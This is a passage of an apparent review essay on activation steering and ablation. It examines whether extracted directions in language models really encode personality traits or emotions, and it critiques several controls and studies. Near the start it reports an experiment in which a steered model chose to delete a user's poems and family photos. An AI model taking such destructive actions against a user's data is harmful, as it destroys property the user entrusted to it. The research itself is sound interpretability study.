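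This problem is clearest in *The Pain Axis*. Tagliabue and colleagues extracted a "pain" direction from 25 open models by comparing sentences about painful situations with sentences about fear, bodily sensations and other controls. Adding it made the models write about worthlessness and failure in response to neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer.

Adding the pain direction also changed the choices of a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B. The model could press one of two buttons, one that would delete the user's poems and family photos and one that did nothing. It chose to delete them 75% of the time with the pain direction added, 13% with random directions and never without steering.

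The ablation test used 100 conversations in which a user insults, gaslights or repeatedly rejects the model. These kinds of conversation moved the models furthest along the pain direction. After ablation, 24 of the 25 models responded essentially as before.

The researchers point out that the models had shown no distress before ablation, so there was no expression of pain to remove. The models had mostly agreed with the user or said that an AI has no feelings. The result shows only that these replies don't depend on the direction. It provides little evidence about whether expressions of pain would depend on it if the models produced any.

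The exception was Gemma 2 2B, which began to treat some of the hostility as a joke. When told that it thinks and feels nothing, it replied, "That's a good one!" It responded this way in 26 of 100 conversations when the researchers removed two versions of the pain direction together, but never without ablation or when they removed a fear, negative-emotion or random direction. The pain direction seems to help this small model recognise hostility, which isn't the same as producing distress.

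A personality study could have the same problem. If a model already gives the most cautious answer to every question about gambling, removing its risk-taking direction can't make its answers more cautious. The researcher first needs a prompt that makes the model take risks.

### Does ablation understate what a direction does?

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Are My Names* that ablation often gives false negatives. They studied how a Gemma model represents its default assistant character and the personas it plays, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of learned directions called features.

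The researchers give two reasons why removing a feature may not change a model's behaviour. The autoencoder may split one representation across several features, so the others still carry the information after one is removed. The model also keeps the same information at more than one token, so it can recover at one position what was removed at another. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it. They chose steering instead, because adding a signal has an effect even when other features carry the same information.

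This argument is a good reason not to treat a failed ablation as proof that a direction does nothing. It applies less strongly to a difference-in-means direction removed at every layer and token, because that direction can combine many features and the removal covers every position. But the model may still represent the trait outside that direction.

The argument also has a weakness, because calling a null result a false negative requires independent evidence that the model normally uses the feature. Steering along the feature can show only that the feature is able to produce the behaviour. The model may ordinarily rely on something else, in which case the ablation result is correct. Danilov and colleagues themselves describe steering as taking the model outside its normal range.

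Backup copies of the direction are a reasonable explanation for a null result only if researchers can find them. To test for a backup, they could ablate the first direction, extract a new one from what remains, and remove both. If the persona difference disappears only when both are gone, the network was redundant. If the difference remains after they remove every direction that separates the personas, something other than a second linear copy must explain the null result.

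### When the model loses more than the trait

Ablation can also eliminate trait-consistent answers by damaging the model. Suppose the ablated model can produce only one rating, whatever the question. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, both personas would score 3.0, the midpoint, and the difference between them would disappear.

That is close to the 3.4 that, in the hypothetical test, indicates a real loss of the trait difference. With only a few items, noise could easily hide the gap. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the ablated model still gives different answers to different items, answers factual questions, and writes normal text.

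Even a return to exactly 3.4 has another explanation. The direction might affect whether the model plays a role, whatever the role's traits. Danilov and colleagues found two features that were active in fewer than 8% of ordinary assistant replies but in nearly all replies for most of the personas. Steering against these features made the model answer as the usual assistant instead of the character. If an "extraversion" direction contained a similar component, removing the direction would make both personas answer like the model without a persona, even though that component had nothing to do with extraversion.

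Adding a second pair of personas would test for this. If ablating the extraversion direction removes only extraversion, a kind persona and a hostile one should still differ in agreeableness by about as much as before. If that difference disappears too, the model has lost something more general than extraversion. Some change would be unsurprising, since directions for different traits overlap.

The loss that Kocielnik and colleagues saw is a different kind of result, because they removed shortcut directions from the steering vector rather than from the model's own activations.

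### Comparing the loss with random removal

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a control for general damage in *Amnesic Probing*, which tested whether BERT, an earlier language model, uses grammatical information to predict words. They trained a classifier to identify a grammatical property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations and removed the directions it used. They repeated this with new classifiers on what remained until none could do better than guessing the most common category.

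Ablation can remove a large part of the activation, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. They concluded that the model uses the property only if removing the targeted directions did more harm than removing the random ones.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Word accuracy after targeted removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 738 | 7% | 12% |
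| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94% | 94% |

Accuracy was 94% before any removal. Removing grammatical relations lowered it by 87 points, but removing random dimensions lowered it by 82, so most of the drop isn't evidence that BERT needs grammatical relations. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves little information of any kind. In the last row, by contrast, removing information about where phrases start did not reduce BERT's accuracy, even though a classifier could identify those starts with 85% accuracy.

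As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct grammatical label and retrained its later layers. Accuracy returned to 93% for detailed parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had probably destroyed other information too.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, random removal now did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. They also tried a method based on differences between class averages, similar to how trait directions are usually computed, which needed to remove only 12 to 45 directions. Removing that many random directions left accuracy at about 94%, while targeted removal lowered it to between 65% and 87%. This test is far more informative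 because the number of directions removed can't explain the drop in accuracy.

Trait studies usually remove a single direction, which avoids the large losses in the first table but makes the random control too easy to pass, because removing one random direction barely changes the activations. In an activation with n dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically 1/√n of the activation's length. At the layer where *From Behavior to Mechanism* extracted its direction, activations have 8,192 dimensions and a median length of 12.1, so removing a random direction changes them by only about 0.13, while removing the real direction may change them far more.

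Matching the lengths of the two vectors doesn't fix this, because ablation removes whatever lies along a vector's direction, regardless of the vector's length. *Nine Emotion Centroids* compares its 37-point loss with a loss of less than one point for random directions of equal length, and concludes that the size of the disturbance can't explain the loss. But removing the random directions probably disturbed the model much less.

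In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen models and removed them while the models classified text as positive or negative. For each text, they removed only a fraction β of the emotion component, chosen so that the activations changed as much as when seven random directions were removed completely. On tweets, removing the emotion component lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than removing the random directions in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the differences were about 0.6 points, and none remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

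These effects could be small even if the models make substantial use of the emotion directions, because matching can make the intervention very weak. Seven random directions out of 2,048 hold about 0.34% of an activation's squared length. If the emotion directions held ten times as much, β would have to be √0.1, or about 0.32, and roughly two-thirds of the emotion component would remain.

Full removal tests how much the model loses when the direction is gone, while matched removal tests whether a change along this direction does more harm than an equally large change elsewhere. A trait study could avoid having to choose between these tests by also fully removing another meaningful direction that holds about as much of the activation, such as one for formality. If the extraverted and introverted personas still differ after that removal but not after removal of the extraversion direction, the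 size of the change can't explain why the difference disappeared.

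## Does the model ordinarily use this direction, and no other?

Even if a steering effect passes every control described so far, the unsteered model may rely on something else for its trait-consistent answers. The direction may also affect several traits, or be one of many that would have steered equally well. Ablating the direction helps show whether the model relies on it, but can miss that reliance if the model also carries the same information elsewhere. Another approach is to examine the model's activations along the direction in ordinary runs.

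### How an unused pathway can produce the right answer

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one input and copy some of its activations into a run on another. Copying only the component along one direction v sets the model's position along v to its value in the source run. This looks safer than steering, because the model reached the copied value by itself. Makelov and colleagues showed that it can still mislead, using a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number x, computes three activations h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

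y = 0×h₁ + 2×h₂ + 1×h₃

so that y = x. The activation h₁ varies with the input, but the output ignores it, so they call it disconnected. They call h₂ dormant, because it could change the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

If the input is 1 and the source run's input was 5, copying h₃ gives activations of (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. We could instead copy the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so this patch adds (2, 2, 0). The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2×2 + 1 = 5. The output changes exactly as if v carried the input. This happens because h₁ varies with the input and h₂ affects the output, but the unpatched network uses neither.

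They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In the test sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first, and found one in one layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. Patching along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name, measured by the gap between the two names' logits, by 46.7%. After they removed the direction's disconnected part, the cut was only 13.5%. Copying the MLP's entire activation, which should transfer whatever it encodes, slightly strengthened the preference.

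By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream cut the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model now favoured the wrong name. The cut was 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that does not affect the relevant later attention heads, and 123.6% when patching the whole residual stream. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that affects those heads most.

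Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these cases illusions. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. They apply the test to h₃, the direction (0, 0, 1) in the small network. The part of h₃ that the output responds to is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so by this test h₃ would count as an illusion even though it is the one direction that carries the signal.

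Their figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length one. They expect rescaling to increase the loss, but rescaling removes it and gives a patched output of 5. Even so, the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in the small network, because the network outputs only one number. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effective part after rescaling, so it passes too. GPT-2's MLP outputs 768 numbers, so the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is more informative.

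Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. In their own replication, patching in the residual stream gave the expected name about 70% of the time, compared with 4% in the MLP. The two groups disagree about how to describe the MLP result, but both find a direction in the residual stream that GPT-2 appears to use. This is mildly reassuring for trait directions, which researchers also take from the residual stream. Everything the model computes at a token passes through that stream, so a signal is less likely to bypass the patch.

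### What ordinary use would look like

Steering can activate a dormant pathway even more easily than patching can, because it doesn't need a disconnected part. In the small network, adding 2 to h₂ raises the output by 4. Using a difference in means offers some protection, because subtracting the average activations for low inputs from those for high inputs gives a multiple of (1, 0, 1), which includes the useless h₁ but not the dormant h₂. In a real model, however, the later layers are nonlinear, so adding a large multiple of an ordinary direction may still activate something that is inactive at normal values. Shih and colleagues needed very long vectors to change a model's answers, which suggests that this can happen.

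Researchers can test whether a model ordinarily uses a direction d by comparing the effect of steering along d with the effect of prompts that shift the model along d. Suppose an extraverted persona prompt puts the model at 9 along d and an introverted one puts it at 4. The logit gap for agreeing with "I am the life of the party" is 3 under the first prompt and −2 under the second, so it rises by about 1 per unit of d. If the model uses d, other prompts that put it at 6 or 7 should give gaps between these two, and adding one unit by steering should raise the gap by roughly 1. If raising the gap by 5 takes a push of 20 units rather than about 5, the steered model is probably reaching its answer in another way.

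The researcher can then swap the two values. Setting the introverted run to 9 along d should raise its gap to about 3, and setting the extraverted run to 4 should lower its gap to about −2. If the introverted run reaches only −1, then d carries about a fifth of the difference between the personas. Makelov and colleagues similarly define a dormant direction as one where values from real inputs leave the output about the same but some other value changes it. The researcher can also copy the whole activation for comparison. If changing d alone has a much larger effect than copying the whole activation, as with the direction in GPT-2's MLP, then d probably isn't part of the normal computation.

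Natural variation can be a hard test to pass. Martorell and Bianchi, for example, could usually steer self-ratings, but those ratings often tracked another state's direction more closely than the direction for the state being rated. Even a successful swap would not establish what d represents, because the two personas may differ in warmth or confidence as well as extraversion, and the copied value would carry those differences too.

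### Steering one trait moves the others

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) measured how much steering along each Big Five direction affects the other four traits. They steered two 8-billion-parameter models toward and away from each trait, asked them interview questions based on the Big Five Inventory, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the replies on all five traits from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in the Llama model's ratings between steering toward and away from each trait, before and after they made the five directions perpendicular to one another.

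| Steered trait | Change in that trait | Largest change in another | Change in that trait, perpendicular vectors | Largest change in another, perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | Neuroticism, −3.5 | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −2.9 | 2.9 | Agreeableness, 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −3.1 | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | Conscientiousness, 2.8 | 3.7 | Neuroticism, −3.1 |
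| Neuroticism | 3.1 | Agreeableness, −3.1 | 3.2 | Agreeableness, −3.1 |

Before the adjustment, steering toward openness lowered neuroticism by more than it raised openness. In the other model, steering toward neuroticism raised neuroticism by only 0.7 and lowered extraversion by 1.2.

The original vectors overlap considerably. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), whose steering method Bhandari and colleagues adopted, reports cosine similarities of 0.68 between extraversion and openness and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that some overlap among concepts is unavoidable, because a model can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. This doesn't explain the overlap among the Big Five, since five perpendicular directions fit easily into 4,096 dimensions.

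Making the vectors perpendicular brought their cosine similarities to practically zero, but most of the side effects remained. Fluency also appeared to decline. Replies steered toward openness had a fluency rating of 5.0 in the earlier study and about 4.4 with the perpendicular vectors, while replies steered away from openness had ratings of 3.8 and about 2.8. The ratings come from different studies, so something other than the adjustment may have contributed to the difference.

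The side effects are less surprising if we distinguish the vector that produces a trait from the features that make a reply score high on it. Let d₁ and d₂ be the steering vectors for two traits. To a first approximation, steering with d₁ changes the second trait's score by d₁·r₂, where r₂ describes how that score responds to the activations. Suppose d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and r₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Although the two steering vectors are perpendicular, adding d₁ raises the second trait's score by about 0.8, while adding d₂ raises it by only about 0.6.

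The judge model may also have added to the side effects. The average scores are in tenths for openness, ninths for agreeableness and eighths for extraversion, matching the number of questions on each trait in the Big Five Inventory. The judge therefore seems to have rated all five traits from answers to one trait's questions. A curt, hostile reply about art could easily get low marks for openness, agreeableness and extraversion together. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the vectors move the model along a broad social axis, but a judge that scored each reply on a general impression would produce much the same pattern.

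Training the vectors in sequence may work better. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains each vector to account for the shift caused by the earlier ones, and reports independent control of several traits.

### Vectors that add up predictably

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. They used the persona-vector method to extract vectors for both poles of each Big Five trait from Qwen2.5-7B. For most traits, scores rose nearly in proportion to the coefficient. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

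Feng and colleagues tested whether the vectors act independently by holding the "outgoing" coefficient at 1 and varying the "compassionate" one from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 on a 100-point scale, while extraversion rose from 84.2 to 86.1, about 15% as much. When Bhandari and colleagues steered Llama toward agreeableness with perpendicular vectors, extraversion changed about two-thirds as much as agreeableness. The gap may be partly due to Feng and colleagues' extraction method, which uses separate questions for each trait, and to the different models and vectors.

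This independence test covers only one pair of traits, and other pairs of trait vectors overlap much more. The cosine similarity is 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable" and 0.60 between "nervous" and "careless". When Feng and colleagues raised the "nervous" coefficient from 0 to 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. They take this as evidence that side effects are small and predictable.

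If the "nervous" and "careless" vectors are about equally long, the same results imply that how careless the model seems depends on more than its position along the "careless" vector. A push of 2 along the "nervous" vector would also move the model 1.2 along the "careless" vector, yet carelessness reached only 18.2. A push of only 1 along the "careless" vector itself raised carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8.

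Finding that the effects of two directions add up predictably is also weaker evidence than it seems. Small pushes have nearly linear effects, so the effects of small pushes along any two directions add up, even if both directions only promote certain words. With larger pushes, additivity is an empirical finding and useful for controlling a model, but it doesn't show what either direction represents.

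### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for side effects much more widely. They studied 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, taking initiative and detecting harmful intent, in two Gemma models and a Qwen model. For each of the 47 to 52 behaviours they could steer reliably, they measured how all the others changed across the doses that left the text intact.

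Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a significant side effect, with 22 to 33 such effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Passing a random-direction control is therefore weak evidence that a vector is specific to its target.

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. It ran from terse replies to more elaborate ones that showed more initiative. In text the models wrote without steering, the leading pattern accounted for only 8.6–10.0% of the variation in the same scores. The judge's habits or ordinary links between the behaviours can't easily explain such a large difference. Steering seems to make behaviours vary together more than they usually do, which is a reason to compare a trait vector's side effects with how the traits vary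 together without steering.

Side effects can also be asymmetric. Steering a Gemma model toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity can't predict such cases because it is the same whichever trait comes first. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

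Ong and colleagues used unsteered text to predict many of the side effects of steering. They fitted a linear map from activations at the steered layer to activations a few layers later, where they trained a classifier-like readout for each behaviour. They then passed each steering vector through the map and the readouts, which gave the right sign for 68–78% of the effects predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common sign was right for 50–58%. This is modest evidence that steering acts partly through relationships the model has in ordinary use, though the map leaves much of the effect unexplained.

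### Could another vector have done the same?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no experiment on outputs can single out one steering vector. Adding a steering vector v at a small strength α changes the token scores by αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the effect unchanged. In the small network, J is (0, 2, 1). Raising h₃ by 1 has the same effect on the output as raising h₂ by 0.5, so steering alone can't distinguish the activation the network uses from the dormant one.

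A real model may not have a v₀ that works for every prompt. J has more rows than columns, because there are more tokens than activation dimensions, so such a vector need not exist. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2's residual stream that left all the later components they checked unaffected.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the ignored space from how the activations vary. In Llama's middle layer, activations over 200 prompts varied appreciably in only 59 of 4,096 dimensions. But a direction in which activations don't vary may still affect the output, as h₂ does in the small network. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that the space in which activations barely vary is the same as the space the model ignores.

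In their main experiment, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B toward five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, with and without a random perpendicular vector added to the steering vector. Automatic classifiers scored the text, and the scores with and without the random vector differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which the researchers treat as negligible. However, the random vector had length 1, and they did not rescale the steering vector. If the steering vector had length 5, the combined vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, so similar results would be unsurprising.

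In another test, which used prompts like those used for extraction, differences reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores, but greater variance would normally make the figure smaller, because the calculation divides by the standard deviation.

They also compared token scores directly, using a perpendicular vector v⊥ as long as the steering vector v. Adding v⊥ to v changed Qwen's scores by 85–105% as much as steering with v had, so v⊥ had a large effect. The researchers emphasise that the change from adding v⊥ was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the difference between steering with v and steering with a random vector. Geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71, because v + v⊥ is one vector length away from v, while a random vector of the same length is about √2 lengths away. Qwen's ratios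 of 0.67 to 0.73 are what we would expect if its scores were equally sensitive to every direction.

In practice, a steering effect doesn't identify a unique vector, though these tests don't establish exact equivalence. Better evidence for this is that Braun and colleagues' nearly perpendicular vectors steered about equally well. Researchers can still narrow the choice by observing activations as well as outputs. In the small network, h₁ varies without affecting the output, h₂ could affect the output but never varies, and only h₃ both varies and affects the output.

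### What if a trait takes up several dimensions?

A defender of the trait interpretation can accept all this and give up only the claim that a trait is a single direction. Extraversion includes sociability and assertiveness, which a model could represent separately. Frising and Balcells note that Big Five traits combine quite different items and that their vectors describe an average personality. They suggest modelling traits with richer subspaces. The best direction may also depend on the model's current state. *Curveball Steering* (2026) shows that local steering directions for concepts such as humour, rudeness and power-seeking vary between regions of the activation space.

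This reply largely answers the argument from non-uniqueness. If sociability lies along (1, 0) and assertiveness along (0, 1), then (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) are perpendicular, but both lie in the plane the model uses. The definition of realizing a trait still applies, with the model's position in the plane replacing its position along one line. The reply has more trouble with the near-perpendicular directions that Kocielnik and colleagues found for reports and behaviour, because each mostly affected its own kind of output. A subspace containing both directions could be used to steer both kinds of output even if no single state in it linked what the model reports to what it does.

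Finding several effective vectors also doesn't show that the trait has several dimensions. The vectors may share one component that produces the whole effect and differ only in parts that don't affect the answers. Removing the shared component from each vector would help to distinguish these cases. If the vectors still steer the model, it can produce the answers in more than one way, and swapping activations between real runs would show which way it ordinarily uses.

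If moving within the "extraversion" subspace changes neuroticism as much as extraversion, adding dimensions to the subspace doesn't make its label more accurate. A defender could reply that the two traits also correlate in people. That reply would be reasonable if steering changed the model's two scores together about as much as they vary together across ordinary prompts.

The claim is also easier to satisfy with a larger subspace. Copying all 4,096 dimensions from an extraverted run would transfer the extraversion along with everything else. Makelov and colleagues also found their patching problem in 100-dimensional subspaces, in a slightly stronger form. A subspace claim therefore needs a fixed number of dimensions, chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another. Swapping values within the subspace should transfer extraversion much better than swapping them within a random subspace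 that holds as much of the activations' variation, and should leave an unrelated difference, such as formality, mostly unchanged.
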